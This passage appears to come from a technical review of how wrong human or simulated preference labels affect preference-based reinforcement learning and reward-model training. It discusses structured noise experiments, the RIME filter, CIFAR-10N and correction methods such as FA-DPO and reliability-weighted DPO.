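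The hopper results of Luu and colleagues allow a slightly better comparison because the robot stays the same. They tested nine methods on both hopper datasets, one with human labels and the other with scripted ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.87, where 1 means an identical order. For the walker, where both datasets had scripted labels, the correlation is only 0.73. So changing the label source changed the ranking no more than changing the dataset did. LiRE fell from second place with scripted labels to fourth with human ones, and DPPO rose from fifth to third, but LiRE's score varied so much between runs that this could be chance.

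None of those nine methods was designed to find wrong human labels. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a test of robustness. Its method starts with a simple reward available before training, such as one for moving the robot's hand closer to an object, and uses preference labels only to learn a correction. On a button-pressing task where the scripted teacher made random mistakes on 10 percent of pairs, an ordinary preference-based method succeeded 16 percent of the time, while three versions of the new method succeeded 47 to 99 percent of the time. With 15 percent mistakes, the ordinary method succeeded 2 percent of the time and the new versions 29 to 49 percent.

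Cao and colleagues then asked five volunteers to label clips of a robot opening a window, with a budget of 400 comparisons. With these human labels, the new method again learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE, the algorithm it builds on. But the method's starting reward gives the robot guidance that does not depend on labels, which should help whatever kind of errors people make. The result is therefore weak evidence about methods that have to work out which labels are wrong.

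The volunteers' labels may also have matched the reward unusually often. Each clip appeared with its total reward on top as a "soft reference", so a volunteer who was unsure could pick the clip with the higher number. The instructions also asked volunteers to avoid ties, so some who saw two clips as equal would have guessed or followed the displayed reward. A study of natural human errors would have to hide the reward and let people say that two clips are equal.

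### Separating error from disagreement

These experiments score the trained agent by the programmer's reward, so an agent that does exactly what its labellers wanted can look like a failure. More labellers and more training runs would not fix this problem. For example, contractors who value hitting the ball in Pong might be pleased with an agent that keeps the ball in play and rarely scores. Researchers could check this by also asking the labellers to judge the finished agents.

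A second improvement would be to match the error rates. Researchers could collect human labels, measure how often they contradict the reward, and flip the same share of scripted labels on the same pairs. If both sets were given to the learner on the same schedule, any consistent difference between the trained agents would have to come from which labels were wrong and in which direction. Ibarz and colleagues came close to this by adding random errors to scripted labels, but their human and scripted labels covered different clips and arrived at different times.

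Earlier work on image classification had a clearer standard of correctness than preference labelling does, since people rarely disagree on principle about whether a photograph shows a cat or a truck. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. Three workers labelled each image, and the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, lets researchers choose among several levels of human error.

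The table compares its error rates with the rates that independent mistakes would produce. The last column assumes that each worker has a 17.7 percent chance of mislabeling any given image and is equally likely to pick any of the nine wrong categories.

| Label used for each image | Wrong labels | Expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| One worker's label | 17–18% | 17.7% |
| Majority of three, with ties broken at random | 9.0% | 6.0% |
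| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 44.2% |

Majority voting removed fewer errors than it would have if workers had erred independently, because they often made the same mistake on the same image. Some of these shared mistakes came from categories that are easy to confuse, such as cats and dogs. Wei and colleagues therefore compared the human labels with synthetic labels that reproduced how often people confused each pair of categories but ignored the individual image. The human errors still differed from the synthetic ones because they depended on what each image looked like.

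Neural networks memorised the human errors more readily than the synthetic ones, and existing training methods handled human errors less well. Filters such as RIME's, which look for labels that disagree strongly with the model's predictions, may therefore miss human errors. If a blurry cat looks like a dog, the model may also predict "dog", and the filter would then keep the wrong label. Preference researchers could run the same kind of matched test on pairs with a clear right answer, such as a correct mathematical solution and a copy with one faulty step.

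## Training on simulated structured errors

Researchers can also simulate errors, without recruiting anyone, to study how training depends on which labels are wrong. They take correct labels from a scripted teacher, decide what share to reverse, and pick the pairs by a rule instead of at random. If the results consistently differ from those of random flips at the same rate, the difference must come from which labels are wrong.

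### Rules for choosing the wrong labels

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, ran a large set of such experiments with simulated robots. Their scripted teacher prefers the clip with the higher total reward, and a noise function N gives the probability of reversing its label on each pair. A constant N produces random flips. They tried four kinds of noise that depend on the pair:

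- **Similarity noise** affects clips that are alike. N is the smaller of 1 and 1/D², where D is the distance between the two clips. They measured D either on the raw record of the robot's states and actions or on a version compressed by a neural network.
- **Magnitude noise** depends on the difference Δ in the average size of some feature, such as the torques at the robot's joints. N is the logistic function of ln(1 + |Δ|), with a minus sign in front if the second clip has the larger torques. The idea is that violent movement makes clips hard to judge.
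- **Margin noise** uses the score gap that the reward model predicts at that point in training. N is 1 if the gap is below a threshold and 0 otherwise, with the threshold set to give the desired error rate.
- **Hybrid noise** ranks pairs by α × (similarity or magnitude score) + (1 − α) × (margin score).

As written, the magnitude formula gives an error rate that averages 50 percent over the two possible orders of the clips, so a lower rate requires further scaling.

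None of these rules creates a directional error, because they reverse labels regardless of which clip is better. A judge who disliked violent movement would err only when the more violent clip was better, but magnitude noise also reverses labels that correctly favour the smoother clip.

### RIME under structured noise

Li and colleagues trained RIME, the method that filters and reverses suspicious labels, at error rates from 10 to 40 percent. The table gives its average return and standard deviation over five runs at 40 percent.

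| Noise | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 120 ± 104 | 309 ± 102 | 102 ± 25 |
| Similarity, raw clips | 360 ± 166 | 270 ± 161 | 89 ± 53 |
| Similarity, compressed clips | 94 ± 90 | 212 ± 107 | 130 ± 45 |
| Magnitude | 271 ± 221 | 114 ± 68 | 107 ± 56 |
| Margin | 113 ± 125 | 2 ± 5 | 120 ± 93 |
| Hybrid of margin and raw similarity | 170 ± 170 | 0.04 ± 0.08 | 91 ± 46 |

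HalfCheetah learned essentially nothing with margin noise, and the difference from random flips is far too large to be chance. Walker did better with similarity noise on raw clips than with random flips, but this difference is less certain because the five runs varied so much. With similarity noise on compressed clips, Walker's return was slightly lower than with random flips. Quadruped did badly in every condition, so its results are weak evidence about which noise is worse.

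The results varied as much between robots as between kinds of noise. Li and colleagues also tested an adversarial noise designed to evade RIME's filter, and counted how often each structured noise gave a lower average return than random flips. This happened in 30 of 32 comparisons for HalfCheetah, 24 of 32 for Quadruped and 11 of 32 for Walker. For Walker, even the adversarial noise did less harm than random flips at all four error rates. The hybrid of margin and magnitude noise did more harm than random flips in all 12 of its comparisons, but Li and colleagues had tried several values of its α and chosen one separately for each robot and error rate, which probably contributed to this result.

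The contrast was clearer on three robot-arm tasks, where magnitude noise depended on how far the robot's hand moved. These are the average returns at a 40 percent error rate:

| Task | Margin noise | Random flips | Magnitude noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | 68 | 1,238 | 2,907 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 37 | 220 | 1,792 |
| Hammering | 451 | 972 | 2,755 |

Li and colleagues suggest that magnitude noise is easier to detect because it follows a visible feature. RIME's filter flags labels that strongly contradict the reward model's predictions. If clips with very different movements also tend to have very different rewards, wrong labels on those pairs will strongly contradict the model. Margin noise puts every error on pairs where the model has no strong prediction to contradict.

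### Does the filter still help?

Li and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, three methods that have no noise correction. They report that RIME was not consistently the best in 94 percent of cases for HalfCheetah, 63 percent for Walker and 56 percent for Quadruped. Their tables of final returns cover eight kinds of noise, including random flips, at four error rates, which gives 32 cases for each task. At least one of the other three methods beat RIME in 26 of these cases for HalfCheetah, 16 for Walker and 9 for Quadruped.

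That is just over half of all cases, but if all four methods were equally good, at least one of the three uncorrected methods would beat RIME about 75 percent of the time. A comparison with PEBBLE alone is fairer, since RIME is PEBBLE with a filter and a warm start added. PEBBLE had the higher return in 30 of 84 cases with structured noise and 4 of 12 with random flips, about a third in both. Structured noise therefore did not generally cancel the benefit of RIME's additions.

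HalfCheetah was the exception: PEBBLE beat RIME in 18 of 28 cases with structured noise but in only one of four with random flips. With 40 percent margin noise, PEBBLE reached 188 ± 158 and RIME 2 ± 5. RIME may have made the problem worse. A reversed label on a close pair has a low enough penalty to pass its filter, and once enough of these labels have skewed the reward model, correct labels start to look wrong and RIME discards or reverses them. However, the two methods did not have exactly the same wrong labels, because margin noise depends on each method's own reward model.

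### A judge that was wrong on 46 percent of pairs

Structured errors can also do much less damage than random flips. Li and colleagues replaced the scripted teacher with three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that can interpret images. In the CartPole task, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and the model compares two images and picks the one in which the pole is closer to vertical. In the soccer task, a robot arm has to move a ball into a goal. Higher returns are better, so the best CartPole results are those closest to zero.

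| Task and size of judge | Wrong labels | Return with the judge's labels | Return with random flips at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

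The smallest judge mislabeled almost half of the CartPole pairs, yet its labels trained a far better policy than random flips did. Most of its errors were on pairs of images in which the pole stood at similar angles. If it labeled those pairs at random and all the others correctly, the random labels must have covered about 92 percent of all pairs. The remaining 8 percent would have been the clearest cases, such as an upright pole against a fallen one, and random flips would have corrupted nearly half of those labels.

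However, random flips gave better results in four of the six comparisons, and no policy solved the soccer task. The two larger judges had only one training run each, so their figures could easily be inaccurate.

### Ten pairs, worked through

Where errors fall can help or hurt, as a small example shows. Suppose a reward model scores clips by multiplying one feature, such as how upright the pole is, by a single adjustable weight. Ten pairs of clips differ on that feature by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units. At the start of training, a correct label pushes the weight up in proportion to the difference, and a wrong label pushes it down by the same amount. If all ten labels are correct, the total push is 55.

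| Errors | Wrong labels, on average | Total push | Majority on each pair after many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips at 30% | 3 | 22 | 10 right |
| Three closest pairs reversed | 3 | 43 | 7 right, 3 wrong |
| Three widest pairs reversed | 3 | 1 | 7 right, 3 wrong |
| Guessing on the three closest pairs | 1.5 | 49 | 7 right, 3 tied |
| Guessing on the six closest pairs | 3 | 34 | 4 right, 6 tied |

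Reversing the labels on the closest pairs leaves almost twice as much of the push on the weight as random flips do, because a mistake about two nearly identical clips hardly moves the weight. Li and colleagues similarly explain the mild effect of similarity noise on raw clips by noting that similar clips usually earn similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm.

Two experiments on language models fit this explanation. *Beyond Binary Preferences* shifted labels of preference strength by one level, which can change the winner only if the preference was slight. Average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 percent, compared with 84.3 percent without noise. Replacing half of the labels with arbitrary ones lowered it to 75.7 percent. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* compared versions of its method. The version with the highest test accuracy did better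 on weak preferences at the expense of strong ones, but it led to worse answers than a version that emphasised strong preferences.

The last column of the table shows how the same errors can harm a reward model. A flexible model can learn each pair almost separately, so it will get the three reversed pairs wrong no matter how many labels it has. With random flips, it would eventually get all ten pairs right.

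The example leaves out that margin noise depends on the reward model's predictions, not the true gaps. Early in training, a model may predict similar scores for a robot that falls and one that stays on its feet because it has not yet learned that falling is bad. Margin noise then reverses the label that would have corrected it. This could explain why the HalfCheetah agent never started to learn, but it doesn't explain why Walker's return was higher under 30 percent margin noise (498) than under random flips (363).

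### Wu's targeted swaps

An experiment with language-model data seems to contradict the ten-pair example. Besides swapping labels at random, Wu swapped them on the 30 percent of HH-RLHF training pairs with the smallest reward margins ("hard" swaps) or the 30 percent with the largest ("easy" swaps). Hard swaps nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while easy swaps left most of it intact.

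Hard swaps changed the smaller model's choices on 40 percent of test pairs, compared with training on the original labels. This is close to the 44 percent Wu found when half of all labels were swapped at random. Easy swaps changed 23 percent of choices, slightly more than the 20 percent for random swaps at the same rate.

In the ten-pair example, reversing the three closest pairs keeps 78 percent of the push, while reversing the three widest removes nearly all of it. Wu's results show the opposite pattern. Wu argues that close pairs supply most of what a reward model learns. Correct labels on clear pairs do stop affecting the model once it fits them, but wrong labels on clear pairs affect it more as it improves, so reversing clear pairs should still do considerable damage.

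A neural network with millions of weights may behave differently from a model with one weight. The result also depends on how Wu calculated the margins, and the paper does not identify the model used. Until someone repeats the experiment with documented margins, it is not strong evidence that errors on close pairs are the most harmful.

Wu targeted close pairs because judges with weak preferences seemed more likely to accept a false report of what they had chosen. Wu found this pattern in the language models tested as judges, but does not report it for the human participants.

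### Reversing is not guessing

Margin noise and hard swaps both flip every label in the chosen group. A judge who behaved this way would get every close pair wrong and give the same wrong answers if asked again. In the lottery experiments, however, people changed their choices mainly on hard pairs.

Someone who cannot tell two clips apart has to guess, and is right about half the time. Guessing on the three closest pairs in the example produces half as many wrong labels as reversing them, and it leaves no pair with a wrong majority. A person would have to guess on 80 percent of pairs to get 40 percent of labels wrong by guessing alone. An experimenter who replaces reversal with guessing must therefore choose between keeping the same pairs and keeping the same error rate.

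Similarity noise has the same fault for very similar clips. Its formula makes the wrong label more likely than the right one when D is below about 1.4, and reverses every label when D is below 1. Capping N at one half would make these labels random guesses instead.

Guessing can be much less harmful than its error rate suggests. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the Bradley-Terry judge, which nearly guesses on close pairs, got a third of the labels wrong, but the scaling trend seen with perfect labels still held. Both conditions used the same initial model and sequence of comparisons, so only the noise differed.

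A shared bias, such as the earlier judge's preference for length, can make people wrong more than half the time, but only in one direction. Neither Li and colleagues nor Wu reversed labels in only one direction, so their experiments do not represent this kind of bias either.

### Similar clips may be easier to compare

Similarity noise also assumes that people find similar options harder to compare. In the rectangle experiment, participants did better with similar shapes for the same difference in area. People may still make more errors on similar clips overall, because those clips usually have similar rewards too. The vision-language judge's mistakes could come from either the similarity or the small reward gap, since two poles at nearly the same angle look alike and are almost equally good. An experimenter could separate these explanations by holding the reward gap fixed and varying how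 different the clips look.

The distinction affects how much damage each error does. Suppose speed and steadiness are equally valuable. In one pair, clip A is one unit faster than clip B and otherwise identical. In another, A is ten units faster but nine units less steady, so it is again better by one unit. A wrong label on the first pair lowers the weight on speed by one unit, while a wrong label on the second lowers it by ten and raises the weight on steadiness by nine.

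If people find the second pair harder, as the moderate utility model predicts, their errors will tend to fall on pairs where each error has a large effect. Guesses in both directions partly cancel out over many such pairs, but errors from a consistent taste for steadiness would not. Similarity noise puts errors mainly on pairs like the first, so it may make structured human errors look milder than they are.

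### Estimating a flip probability for each pair

If error rates vary between pairs, a training method could try to estimate them. FA-DPO, the method proposed in *When Human Preferences Flip*, does this with a logistic regression on six numbers: the average and the absolute difference of the two answers' lengths, of their log-probabilities under the language model, and of the rewards that DPO implicitly gives them. The paper's reasoning is that long or unusual text is harder to judge, and that a small reward difference signals an uncertain preference.

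The regression gives each pair a flip probability ε. If p is the probability that the language model gives to the recorded choice, the loss for that label is

−ln[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

In ordinary DPO, the label pushes the model toward the recorded choice with weight 1 − p. FA-DPO multiplies this weight by

(1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε]

When p is 0.5, the weight is 0.5 if ε is zero, 0.4 if ε is 10 percent, and zero if ε is 50 percent, so the method ignores a label that is no better than a guess. If ε is 80 percent, the weight is −0.3, and the label pushes the model away from the recorded choice, undoing a likely reversal. The regression first learns from the partly trained language model during a warm-up period, and FA-DPO then alternates between updating the regression and the language model.

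The reported gains are very large. The table shows how often Pythia-1B, a small language model, ranked test pairs correctly after training with different shares of reversed labels. The competing methods include robust DPO, which assumes that all labels are flipped at the same rate.

| Dataset and flip rate | DPO | Best rival | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, none added | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
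| UltraFeedback, 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| HH_Golden, none added | 98.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| HH_Golden, 20% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| HH_Golden, 40% | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |

FA-DPO was slightly more accurate with 40 percent of labels reversed than with 20 percent, which suggests that the reversals were easy to find. The researchers generated them with a logistic model that used the same kind of features as FA-DPO. They reversed every pair with a predicted flip probability of at least 80 percent and no others. The noise therefore followed a fixed rule based on content, and a method that learned the rule could undo it. In a harder test, FA-DPO used only the length features, but its estimates still clearly separated reversed pairs from the rest.

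People are unlikely to choose the worse answer on every pair that meets some condition on length. If they guessed on those pairs, half of the labels would be right, and reversing them all would still leave half wrong. FA-DPO could then at best learn to ignore those pairs. Its training loss allows for this, but the experiments did not test it.

The experiments did not use identified human errors either. Language models supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, and the winners in HH_Golden are so clear that ordinary DPO ranks almost 99 percent of pairs correctly. The test closest to natural errors used UltraFeedback without added flips, though those errors are a language model's. FA-DPO improved accuracy by five percentage points over DPO, but its answers beat the starting model's 66.9 percent of the time, compared with 67.0 percent for DPO. The estimates also face the identification problem,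 since a high flip rate and a weak preference can produce the same labels.

### Other corrections and the limit of one label

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* gives each pair its own reliability weight w instead of using a list of features. It sets the probability of the recorded choice to wp + (1 − w)(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for that choice before weighting. The label counts in full when w is 1, has no effect when w is 1/2, and counts as reversed when w is 0. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model's prediction clearly contradicts the label.

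The paper also proves a limit that applies to every method with one label per pair. Suppose the true reward gap d is known, a Bradley-Terry judge made the original choice, and a flip is as likely as not. The best possible test for whether someone flipped the label is still wrong with probability

1 / [1 + exp(|d|)]

The chance that the worse answer is labelled as preferred is 27 percent for a gap of 1 and 0.7 percent for a gap of 5. To find every flip in a dataset of n labels, every gap must be slightly larger than ln n. For 100,000 labels, ln n is 11.5, which corresponds to odds of 100,000 to 1 in favour of the better answer on every pair.

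The limit is stricter when flips are rare. At a gap of 1 and a flip rate of 10 percent, about 32 percent of labels will contradict the scores by favouring the lower-scoring answer. Roughly three-quarters of these are the judge's original choices, and the rest are flips. At this flip rate, a contradictory label is probably a flip only if the gap exceeds ln 9, or about 2.2. A method that reverses contradictory labels on closer pairs will therefore alter more original choices than it restores.

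The paper's proof that its method works allows label flips to depend on the content of the pair in any way, which is an advance over proofs that assume random flips. But the proof requires the reward gaps to grow faster than ln n, with few pairs near a tie, and the initial DPO fit to point in the right direction. Human errors on close pairs fall outside the first condition, and a strong shared bias could violate the second.

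*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* instead compares labels across similar texts. Its method, SelectiveRM, measures how far each rating of a single answer differs from the model's predictions for similar texts. It then excludes the ratings that differ most, ideally about as many as there are wrong labels. With flips added to HelpSteer, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063, compared with 0.066 for the best competing methods. According to the paper, the method may fail if errors resemble the systematic patterns of correct labels. A shared preference for long answers produces such errors, because similar long answers will all have inflated ratings.

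*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows a different flip rate for each direction of the label. Its derivation shows that the ideal weight for a label depends on both the flip rates and the strength of the preference. It concludes that the reward gap alone may not be enough to judge a label's reliability, so its weighting network also uses the sum of the two answers' rewards.

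Li and colleagues tried a simpler method for cases where the type of error is known. For Walker with similarity noise, they down-weighted or removed the most similar pairs. This consistently beat RIME when the share of pairs they treated this way matched the true error rate. A version that doesn't require knowing the error rate, training on only the least similar half of the pairs, still helped when 30 or 40 percent of labels were wrong. But if people judge similar clips more reliably at a given reward gap, this method could discard some of their most accurate labels while keeping some of the least accurate ones.
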